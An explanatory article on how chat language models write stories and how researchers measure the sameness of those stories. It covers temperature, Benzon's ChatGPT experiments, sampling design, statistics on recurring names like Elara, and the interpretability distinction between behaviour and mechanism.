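# Inferring how language models write stories from their outputs, and what looking inside the model adds

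## How a chat model writes a story and what can be asked about it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation, and people often ask them for stories. The stories are fluent and oddly alike, with the same names, settings and happy endings recurring even when the prompts don't ask for them. To find out why, researchers can study just the prompts and the stories, or they can study the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Both approaches require a few facts about how these programs produce text.

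### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that".

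The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most likely one every time, which is called greedy decoding. The same text then always leads to the same continuation, and the prose comes out generic and repetitive. Chat models therefore usually sample, which means the software draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100. But a vocabulary holds many unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that plain sampling picks an odd one fairly often and spoils the sentence.

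The most common remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ. The model starts by giving each token *i* a raw score *u*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the top candidates, and a higher one evens them out. For the four words in the textbook the numbers are these:

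| Token | Raw score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If the four words were names for the hero of a story, the top name would appear in about 44 of 100 stories at temperature 1 and 95 at temperature 0.1, even though the model would be the same. How often a name recurs therefore depends on the temperature setting as well as the model, so anyone who publishes such a count should also publish the setting.

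Sampling is also why the same prompt gives a different story each time. The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so a small early difference affects everything after it. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Even if the most likely token had a 95% chance at every step, the chance of drawing it 600 times in a row would be about 4 in 100 trillion, so we shouldn't expect to see the same story twice, word for word. We do need to explain why the hero's name or the happy ending stays the same when the wording varies so much.

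### What else the model is reading

A chat model continues a longer text than the one the user typed. The text normally begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation without showing them to the user. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as 1,700 words. Everything that the user and the model have written in the current session follows. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), only the text from which the model computes its predictions, but that can be enough to change the story.

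Bill Benzon, a student of language and literature, spent much of 2023 getting ChatGPT to tell stories. In *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), he describes asking it for true stories about heroes. One of these, about the education activist Malala Yousafzai, was short. He then asked for heroes from earlier centuries, and ChatGPT wrote longer stories of several paragraphs. When he returned to Yousafzai in the same session, her story also had several paragraphs. Stories from one session are therefore not independent draws. Later that year, Benzon compared ten stories from one session with ten from separate sessions to see the difference.

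### From base model to chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. At each position in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the average negative logarithm of this probability. The resulting base model continues text, so if someone types "Write a story." it may well continue with a second writing exercise.

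Two further stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into a model that answers requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it, still by next-token prediction, on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected (usually by people), so that it produces responses like the accepted ones.

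A storytelling habit can therefore have several sources, and the finished story looks the same whichever one produced it. The model might have picked up the habit from fiction on the web, from a few thousand sample stories in the instruction data, or from raters who preferred gentle endings to bleak ones.

### Layers and hidden states

The network that turns the text into probabilities is, in most current models, a transformer. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, a transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens only, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it has computed to the vector. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for example,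 the vector for "it" draws heavily on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state, and the model uses the latest token's hidden state at the top layer to score possible next tokens. A story of 600 tokens in a model with 96 layers involves 57,600 hidden states. The model computes all of them from the text so far and carries nothing else from one token to the next. If it has anything like a plan for the ending, that plan must be in those states, and the model must be able to work it out from the words already written.

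### What an investigator may look at and change

How much anyone can find out about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, using terms partly taken from software testing. With black-box access, people can write inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities or some hidden states. White-box access covers everything in the model, including the weights, and allows people to train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system, which would include training data.

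Behavioural methods need only black-box access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines behavioural interpretability as studying a model through input-output pairs on a finite set of test inputs. Someone who studies stories this way can change the prompt, the earlier conversation, the opening of the story and sometimes the temperature, but sees only the text the model produces.

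In the same survey, a study must meet two conditions to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must examine the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by swapping one hidden state for another and observing how the output changes. A probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from hidden states, meets only the first condition. It becomes part of a mechanistic study once researchers use its results to change the model's behavior.

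### Four claims about a lighthouse keeper

Some language models repeatedly write stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found the name in 26.5% of 20,000 stories from four models. Suppose that in most of one model's stories about him, a storm also puts out the lamp shortly before the end. An investigator might want to make any of four claims about this pattern.

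| Claim | In the case of Elias | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | When a prompt asks for a story and nothing more, the model tends to write about Elias and the failing lamp | Many stories, sampled with the same prompt and settings |
| Origin | The model tells this story because of certain texts or preferences in its training | The training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), or a second training run without the suspect texts |
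| Information | Before the story mentions a storm, the hidden states already indicate that the lamp will fail | Hidden states recorded during the writing, and a probe that works on stories it has not seen |
| Mechanism | A particular part of the computation makes the lamp fail | A change to that part, followed by a change in the ending |

A regularity is the easiest of these to establish, and it lets people predict what the model will write next time, but it doesn't show how the model produces its stories. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs from identical inputs through radically different computations. For example, one model might have the storm settled by its second sentence, while another might settle nothing in advance and write each sentence so that bad weather becomes a little more likely in the next. Readers could not tell from the stories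 which process had produced them.

The question "why Elias?" can be answered with an origin in the training data or a mechanism inside the model, so the two are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues distinguish them, saying that tracing a behaviour to training data attributes it entirely to the data and ignores the computation in between. Someone could find the documents that taught a model about Elias and still not know what happens inside it when it writes the name. Nor would finding the hidden states that produce the name tell a researcher which texts put them there.

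Claims most often go beyond the evidence in the step from information to mechanism, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about that step. It uses a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations on the lowest rung (does A go with B?), interventions above them (does changing A change B?), and counterfactuals at the top (in this one case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Suppose a probe predicts the storm with high accuracy from the hidden states in the opening paragraph. The model may represent the storm in advance, but the probe could be just as accurate if the hidden states only register the word "lighthouse", which is already on the page, and the probe has learned that lighthouse stories have storms in them.

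To separate the two, the researcher has to change the suspected storm information inside the model, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the lamp still fails. If the ending changes, that part of the computation matters under the conditions of the test. It may not be the only mechanism, because the model may have other ways of producing the same ending.

From this, Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers should first decide what quantity would answer their question, and only then choose a method that measures it. People who begin with the method tend to claim more than their evidence supports. They collect a few hundred stories and claim to have found a plan, or they train a probe and claim to have found an intention. Unequal access adds to the temptation, because anyone with a chat window can gather stories, while outsiders cannot inspect the weights of ChatGPT or Claude. *Agentic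 Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, reports that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. Its three levels correspond to regularity, information and mechanism. None corresponds to origin, because the levels concern how the model works now, not how it came to be.

### Where the practice came from

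Benzon began playing with ChatGPT on 1 December 2022, with no particular aim. A friend, Rich Fritzon, sent him a hero story that ChatGPT had written, and he used the same prompt to get two more. In a blog post of 8 January 2023, *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT*, he put the three side by side in a table. Two of the stories differed in several surface details, and he thought a single underlying difference might explain them all.

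The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had studied myths this way. He compared one myth with a slightly different one, described the difference as a "transformation", and continued through hundreds of myths. He was limited to myths that people had already told, but Benzon could ask for new stories. In his working paper *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023), Benzon gave ChatGPT a story, asked for another just like it except for one change, and recorded what else changed.

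By mid-March 2023 Benzon had more than 300 stories, he wrote in a comment on the Language Log post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*. He repeatedly used four prompts, asking for a story, a story about a hero, a realistic story and a true story. The first two nearly always produced fairy tales. He could not find a sad story among the 100 to 200 that those two prompts had produced by then, though ChatGPT would write one if he asked for it. Benzon found this hard to reconcile with the standard account, which he quoted from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, that the program picks one token at a time without a "global plan". He thought something like a global plan was encoded in the weights.

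Other commenters disagreed. One suspected that OpenAI had added templates or scripts on top of the language model. Another thought that the stories people write were enough of an explanation, because if nearly every version of the beanstalk tale ends happily, the model's version will too. "Ultimately, yes," Benzon replied, but he was asking about the internal operations of ChatGPT.

Benzon had found a regularity, and in his working paper he is fairly careful to distinguish it from an explanation. He describes three levels: the behaviour seen in the experiments, the transformer at the bottom, and between them a hierarchy of probabilities for the whole story, its segments and its sentences. The hierarchy would explain the stories, but he calls it a conjecture.

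## Sampling the story a model tells by default

To find out what a model writes by default, an investigator uses the shortest possible prompt to ask for a story, repeats the request many times and counts what recurs. Most of the effort goes into choosing the wording, the model and its settings, how to divide the requests into sessions, how many stories to collect and how to sort them. Benzon ran a small experiment of this kind on 13 October 2023.

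### Benzon's twenty stories

He prompted ChatGPT with the single word "story" ten times in one session, then once in each of ten new sessions. Because ChatGPT takes the whole session into account, he expected the ten stories from the single session to vary more than the ten from separate sessions.

Nineteen of the twenty stories were the same sort of fairy tale, in which a protagonist sets out into a magical world, learns or finds something there, and returns to enrich the place she came from. The exception, the sixth story in the single session, has no magic. A girl named Lily ventures into an urban garden and meets an artist called Jasper, and they make chalk drawings everywhere and teach other people to do the same. The protagonist was named Elara in two of the first ten stories and five of the second ten.

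The Elara counts suggested to Benzon that his guess about variety was right, though he called the count "quick and dirty" and said it needed confirming. In the abstract of his write-up, he presents the greater variety as a finding, without these caveats.

He reasoned that a one-word prompt places no restrictions on the story, so the recurring tale must come from ChatGPT itself. Lacking other information, he assumed the tale was an abstraction over all the stories in the training data. He called it ChatGPT's prototypical story and "a clue about the structure of the underlying model".

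Twenty stories can be evidence of a pattern, but this conclusion is also about where the pattern came from and how the model produces it. Benzon himself supposed that the later training for conversation had affected the stories, and we can't tell how much from the stories alone.

### The wording of the request

A prompt for this purpose should mention as little as possible. If it asks for a brave girl in a forest, the forest in the resulting story isn't evidence of the model's default setting. "Story" is about as bare as a prompt can be, but it is only one wording, and another might bring out a different default.

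Earlier in the year, Benzon had typed "Tell me a story" between 30 and 100 times and kept getting Jack, the beanstalk and the giant, as he told the Language Log blog for *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*. Seven months later, the prompt "story" gave him stories about explorers. Both the prompt and the version of ChatGPT had changed, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

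Using several paraphrases of the prompt from the start avoids half of this problem. Hamilton and Mimno generated their 20,000 stories by sending each model five paraphrases, ranging from "Write a story" to "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. Rewording often makes little difference. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models 100 open-ended requests and collected eight responses to each request from each model. Paraphrasing the request each time made the responses only slightly more varied. A default that appears under all five wordings probably doesn't depend on any one of them. If the default changes with the wording, the investigator should report the results for each wording separately, because a pooled figure wouldn't describe any of them.

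### The model and its settings

Benzon worked in ChatGPT's chat window, where OpenAI chooses the model version, system prompt and temperature, and can change any of them without telling the user. ChatGPT can now also draw on a user's earlier sessions, so a new session is independent of them only if that feature is off.

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send requests directly to the model. The investigator chooses the model version, writes or omits the system prompt, and can send thousands of requests that share no history. But the results describe the model in the investigator's set-up, and people who use the chat product may see different results.

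*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system prompt can affect a model's responses. The team built a program that searches for system prompts that make a model's responses differ from one another, then picks one of these prompts at random for each response, without changing the model's weights. Averaged over three models and four creative tasks, diversity as rated by another language model rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale. These prompts were selected for this effect, and an ordinary instruction does far less. When the *NoveltyBench* team told models in the system prompt to give each user a novel answer, variety barely rose. Still, someone who can't see the system prompt can't rule out that it is partly responsible for the default story.

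Even through an API, investigators cannot always choose the temperature. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could not change it when they tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In such cases, investigators can only note that the provider's setting applied. When they can choose, the sensible temperature is 1, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

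An unannounced update can ruin a comparison. Benzon noticed that ChatGPT's stories were longer in the version of 13 February 2023. If someone collects 100 stories with one prompt on Monday and 100 with another on Friday, and the company replaces the model on Wednesday, any difference between the two sets could come from the prompt or from the new model. No statistical test can separate the two, because every story from the first prompt also comes from the old model. Collecting more stories this way would make the difference look more certain without showing what caused it.

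The best protection against a model update during sampling is to specify a dated version, if the provider offers one, and to send the two prompts in random order over the same period, so that any update affects both. Benzon's twenty stories all came from the 25 September version on a single morning, so an update probably did not affect them.

### One session or many

To sample the default story, each request should go in its own session, so that the model starts from the same text every time and the stories are independent draws from the same probabilities. Independent draws can still be very similar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three stories that a model wrote in response to separate requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam wonders why.

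Benzon guessed that a model would vary its stories if it could see its earlier ones. There is good evidence for this on simpler questions. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in a single conversation, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. When they asked GPT-4o to choose randomly among four options, its most common answer made up 77% of responses in fresh contexts but only 29% in a conversation, close to the 25% of an even spread. When they asked for its preference, the share fell less, from 89% to 68%.

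A hero's name may be more like a random choice, and the happy return home more like a preference. This is only a guess, but it would fit Benzon's stories, in which the names varied but the plot hardly changed.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking for a list in one response makes whole stories more varied. *Verbalized Sampling* had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes written as a list scored 2.93, against 1.83 for jokes from separate requests, so seeing the earlier jokes evidently helped. Stories scored nearly the same either way, at 2.76 for lists and 2.74 for separate requests. Geng and colleagues, who tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, got better results from lists. In their tests, asking for a list often produced more variety than earlier methods designed for that purpose.

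A shared session can also make answers more uniform. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap (2026)* gave 19 model configurations moral dilemmas about healthcare, including a choice between two patients. The models chose to decide at random 83% of the time when all the scenarios were in one session, compared with 64% when each question came in a separate prompt. Because the questions were different, the models had less reason to avoid repeating an earlier answer, and their approach to one question may have carried over to the next.

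Benzon's guess was therefore reasonable but could easily have been wrong, and one session of ten stories can't test it. If the first story has an unusual hero by chance, that may influence the other nine. A proper test would compare many sessions of ten stories with many stories each written in its own session.

Sampling a model's default story also requires a measure of chance variation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models (2026)*, a study of how a model's confidence changes during a conversation, includes a control that would also suit stories, in which the model answers the same question five times in fresh contexts. The variation among those five answers is noise, and only variation beyond it counts as an effect of the conversation.

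### How many stories

Even if we ignore the dependence within the session, the Elara counts are weak evidence. Seven of the twenty stories had an Elara. If she were equally likely in both groups, the probability that exactly *k* of the seven would fall in the first group of ten is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 7 − *k*) / C(20, 7)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one, here those with two or fewer in the first group or five or more. The sum is 27,120/77,520, or about 0.35. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in about one experiment in three.

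Benzon predicted the direction of the difference, so he could fairly use a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of 0.17. To reach the usual 0.05 threshold on the two-sided test, he would have needed eight Elaras in the second group, given the two in the first. He also singled out Elara after seeing the stories, and choosing a name because it stands out tends to exaggerate the difference.

This result doesn't rule out a difference between sessions, because ten stories per group would probably miss one. If Elara's true rates were 20% and 50%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 13% of the time. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 39 stories per group by the standard formula, or about 45 with Fisher's test, which is stricter. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% as reliably would take nearly 400 per group.

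The recurring plot is on much firmer ground. A common way to put a margin of error on a proportion is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of stories and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 19 stories out of 20 it runs from about 76% to 99%. The formula assumes independent draws, which the ten stories from the single session were not. But Lily was in that session, so all ten of the others fit the pattern, and ten out of ten gives an interval of 72% to 100%. For that prompt and that version of ChatGPT, we can be fairly confident that the tale of exploration and return was what it usually wrote.

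Larger samples narrow the interval, though slowly:

| Independent stories | Interval if half have the feature | Interval if 95% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 89% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 93% to 96% |

Twenty stories are enough to spot a strong default but far too few to establish what a model never writes. A kind of story that makes up 5% of the output has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of twenty. If a kind of story is absent from *n* independent stories, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Benzon earlier found no sad story among 100 to 200. If those stories had been independent, the upper limit on the rate of sad stories would be between 1.5% and 3%.

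### Records and sorting rules

Benzon published all twenty stories in full, along with the prompt, the date and the ChatGPT version, so anyone can repeat the counts. A study that uses an API should also save the system prompt, the settings, the time of each request, and every refusal and unfinished response. If a model declines to write some kinds of story, discarding the refusals makes the remaining stories look more typical than they are.

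The investigator should write the rule for sorting the stories before reading any of them, because someone who has already read them knows which rule will give the tidier answer. Benzon's description of the default combines a plot (someone ventures out and benefits her community) with a setting (a world of magic). Lily ventures into a garden and teaches people to draw, so her story arguably has the plot and lacks only the magic. Under a rule about plot alone, the count might be 20 out of 20. The difference is small here, but in a closer case the choice of rule could decide the result.

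The rule also determines what counts as variety. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues treated two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They counted two stories with the same plot but different names as the same story. By that standard, swapping Elara for another explorer adds no variety, and Benzon's two sets would look almost identical. A rule based on names is just as legitimate, as long as the investigator chose it in advance and claims only that the names vary.

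Rules for names also need care. Hamilton and Mimno instructed a language model to list only the characters' first names and to copy them exactly from the story. If people do the sorting, it is better if they don't know which prompt or session a story came from.

The strictest way to commit to a rule is to preregister it, which means filing the analysis plan before collecting the data. In 2023, the year of Benzon's experiment, Acerbi and Stubbersfield preregistered their whole analysis of how ChatGPT retold material from five earlier experiments with people (*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*).

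### An early design on a larger scale

Sil Hamilton's *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), a study of three OpenAI models, is now dated, but its design is still instructive. Each prompt described an author by education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, and specified an audience and a type of story. Each of these six features had three possible values, usually including "not specified", which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Hamilton put each combination into two forms of prompt ("you are" and "write in the style of") and gave both to all three models through the API at a temperature of 1, collecting one story each time, for a total of 4,374.

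A topic-sorting program could not group most of the stories from the two older models, but those from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, fell into recognisable clusters. One cluster had the keywords "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories, whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model showed mode collapse, meaning that its output was concentrated on a few of many possibilities, and suspected that too much post-training had caused it.

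Because the stories are spread over so many prompts, each value of each feature, such as "folktale", appears in 486 stories per model. That is enough to estimate how often a name occurs in folktales to within about five percentage points. If the name Amara turns up across all the descriptions, no single description can be the cause. But with only one story per prompt, we can't tell how much stories from the same prompt would vary.

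The design is also poorly suited to finding a default. Only one of the 729 combinations is a request for a plain story with everything else unspecified, so each model wrote just two stories under conditions similar to those of Benzon's experiment. The limit of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, may have cut some stories off before the end, so a study of happy endings or journeys home would need a higher limit.

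Hamilton warned that OpenAI would withdraw several of the models during 2024, which would make the experiment hard to repeat. He advised researchers to use models with openly available weights, because anyone can keep a copy of such a model and sample the same version years later.

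## Measuring how alike the sampled stories are

The names in Benzon's stories vary, but the plots look nearly identical. Investigators can also compare words or events, and each of these units needs its own measure.

### Words, names, events and plots

The simplest unit to compare is the word. Hamilton and Mimno found that 88.3% of their 20,000 stories contained at least one of 11 words, which included names, places and professions. A count like this is easy to repeat, but the result depends on which words are chosen and on story length, because a longer story has more chances to contain one. A word that occurs at random, on average once every 1,000 words, would appear in about 26% of 300-word stories and 63% of 1,000-word stories.

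A program can extract every character's name and count the repeats without a list of names chosen in advance.

Comparing the events in stories requires a set of labels for them. The folklorist Vladimir Propp made one in 1928 for Russian folktales, with 31 "functions" such as the hero's departure or the fight with the villain. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to Chinese web novels, with 34 functions, and uses it to label three models' continuations of the same passage. In three of the five continuations by a model called Doubao, the sequence was an opening scene, news of a misfortune, new information, a fight, the arrival of a helper, the hero's response and a gain in power. The other two were the same except that the hero lost his memory instead of fighting. The other models' sequences varied more.

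Comparing whole plots requires a human or machine reader to judge how similar two stories are. One measure, the Sui Generis score, is based on plot elements that recur across many continuations of one story. For another, a reader compares three complete stories at a time.

### The chance that two characters share a name

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measures the variety of names by the collision probability, the chance that two characters drawn at random from all the stories have the same name. The number of different names is a poor measure of variety because it grows with the number of stories.

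Suppose the stories contain *N* named characters, and *c*ᵢ of them have name *i*. The first draw gives name *i* with probability *c*ᵢ/*N*. That leaves *c*ᵢ − 1 characters with the name among the remaining *N* − 1, so the second draw gives it again with probability (*c*ᵢ − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all the names gives

*P*(same name) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

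The result is 0 if every name is different and 1 if all the characters share one name. If the characters are drawn independently, the expected value doesn't depend on the number of characters, so samples of different sizes can be compared.

If one name in a set of ten occurs five times and the other five occur once each, only the repeated name contributes to the sum, so the collision probability is 5 × 4 / (10 × 9), or 0.22. If one name occurs twice and the other eight once each, it is 2 × 1 / (10 × 9), or 0.02. The second set has only 1.5 times as many distinct names as the first (nine against six), but its collision probability is ten times lower. If Elara was the only protagonist's name that recurred, the collision probability would be 0.22 for Benzon's ten separate sessions and 0.02 for his single long one. Chance could easily have produced that difference, so even a tenfold gap means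 little with ten names per set.

### Banning the favourite names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt gave five elements, as pictures or as a list, and the story had to use them in order. When the models named their characters freely, the mean collision probability was 7.3%, the same as if each model chose among about 14 equally common names.

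The researchers then tried several ways of reducing the repetition. To see whether each one removed the repetition or only changed the names, they split the sum into known and emergent names. A name counted as known if it made up at least 2% of a model's characters in the free condition, and any other name that recurred counted as emergent. They also checked how many of the names appeared in official registers of real first names.

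| Condition | Known repetition | Emergent repetition | Real names (English stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming | 7.0% | 0.2% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| A second model reviews the names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban nearly eliminated the old favourite names, but new ones took their place. Gemma 3 27B, which had favoured Tiber and Elara, named 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam in about 200 stories. The researchers call this the balloon effect because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Even so, total repetition fell by more than three quarters, and the average share of the most common name fell from 21% of characters to 8%. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect.

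Displacement suggests that the habit isn't tied to a few particular names. When Elara is banned, the model turns to another favorite, which a fixed list of overused names would miss. But even a model that only skipped the banned names would show some displacement. Suppose those names had made up 60% of its characters, which is plausible, since the top five alone averaged 45%. Each remaining name would then become 2.5 times as common, and the collision probability among them would rise by a factor of 2.5², or 6.25. That would raise the emergent part from 0.2% to 1.25%, close to the 1.4% in the table.

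A ban is also part of the prompt and can change the story in other ways. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. Checking whether the unbanned names keep their relative frequencies after a ban could show how much of the displacement is simple rescaling. That would describe the model's choices more exactly, but it wouldn't show how the model computes them.

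The researchers' own method, speculative naming, reduced the mean collision probability to 0.4%, the same as choosing at random from about 250 equally common names. The model writes the story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. In the strictest version, a program looks for sets in which every name is still rare, both in the model's freely named stories and in the current run, and picks the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

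Part of this success is guaranteed, as the researchers acknowledge, because the program rejects the same repetitions that the measure counts. However, even without rejection, the placeholders and multiple proposals lowered the figure to 0.8%. The main analysis also favors the method because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and about 40% of the names the method produced had a second part, compared with 3 to 5% under free naming. Counting only first names gives a figure of 1.0%, which is still a large improvement but hardly better than the 1.1% that the reviewing model achieved under the same rule.

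### Comparing three stories at a time

Judging which of two stories is closer to a third is easier than rating how similar two plots are on a scale from one to ten. D K and Hatzel (2026) based their study, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, on this easier judgment. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, then picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. Human judges were told to consider the theme, the course of events and the outcome, and to ignore style, names, setting and length.

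The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post prompts and others reply with stories. The researchers chose 44 prompts with two stories each. Every story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have read the other's. Ten models then wrote two stories for every prompt. Combining each reference with every pair of writers gave 53,240 triplets.

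People judged 100 of these triplets, with one annotator in India and one in Nigeria for each. The two agreed 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the reference came from one model, and one candidate came from another model and the other from a person, the annotators picked the model's story in 91% of their judgments.

An automatic judge handled the full set. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, a second model turned each summary into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closer to the reference story's won. The researchers then calculated a self-similarity rate for each writer. Among the triplets in which exactly one candidate has the same writer as the reference, this is the share in which that candidate won. A rate of 50% would mean that a writer's stories are no closer to each other than to everyone else's.

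The rate was between 80 and 90% for most of the larger models, but 73.9% for Kimi K2.5. It was 30.8% for humans, whom the study treats as a single writer. A person's story was therefore usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like an average story. Such a story would be close to many human stories that are far from one another, just as the centre of a circle is closer to most points on the edge than those points are to each other.

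The human rate changes with the models in the comparison, which fits this explanation. When GPT-5 judged the stories directly, the human rate was 6.8% alongside four leading models, 21.6% alongside three mid-sized ones, and 50% alongside three versions of a small model whose stories were completely unlike human ones. A self-similarity rate from one study therefore can't be applied to another that uses different models.

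### Checkpoints, temperature and requests for difference

The small model was OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from several stages of training. D K and Hatzel compared the checkpoints after instruction tuning, after preference alignment, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. The instruction-tuned checkpoint had the lowest self-similarity of all ten models, at 62.6%. Stories from the two later checkpoints were more alike, both within each checkpoint and between the two. This suggests that plots became more uniform after instruction tuning. The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so the study can't show how training up to that point affected the plots.

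*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include the base model. It had four checkpoints of the larger OLMo 32B continue published human stories and measured how much the style of the continuations varied from story to story. The variance was about six times the human level for the base model, 0.84 times after instruction tuning and about half the human level after the later stages. The first drop may come partly from the set-up, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the others also received an instruction. This difference doesn't explain the second drop, which matches the result for plots.

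Temperature had a noticeable effect only on the instruction-tuned 7B checkpoint. As D K and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1, that checkpoint's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while the later checkpoints hardly changed. (A different automatic judge made these comparisons, so the figures don't line up with the 62.6% above.)

The researchers also had the models in each group take turns, showing each one all the earlier stories and asking it to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell but mostly remained higher than the similarity between models, and the stories were still much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. The request evidently didn't make the models write like a group of different people. It may have had more effect than the rates show, however, because the judge only chose which candidate was closer and so couldn't indicate that all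 the stories had moved apart.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

D K and Hatzel tested three automatic judges on the 100 triplets that people had judged. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 81% of the time when it judged the stories directly, the method based on summaries 82%, and a small model trained for the task 77%. Those rates are not far below the 86% agreement between annotators, but they average over easy and hard cases. When a human wrote the reference story and models wrote both candidates, the summary method and the small model agreed with people only half the time, no better than guessing. The annotators also agreed with each other less often in those cases, 73% of the time.

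When GPT-5 reported the highest confidence in its answer, its agreement with people rose to 92.8%. Keeping only those answers makes the data more reliable but also selects the easier triplets, as the researchers point out. The three judges are also not independent, because GPT-5 wrote the summaries used by one and made the judgments used to train another. Any bias in how GPT-5 reads stories could therefore affect all three.

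Human annotators' judgments directly support the claim that models' stories resemble each other. Evidence that human stories are less like each other than like a model's comes much more from automated measures. The annotators saw only 11 triplets with a human reference, a human candidate and a model candidate, and picked the model's story as closer to the reference in eight of them. The 95% interval for that proportion runs from 43% to 90%, which includes an even split.

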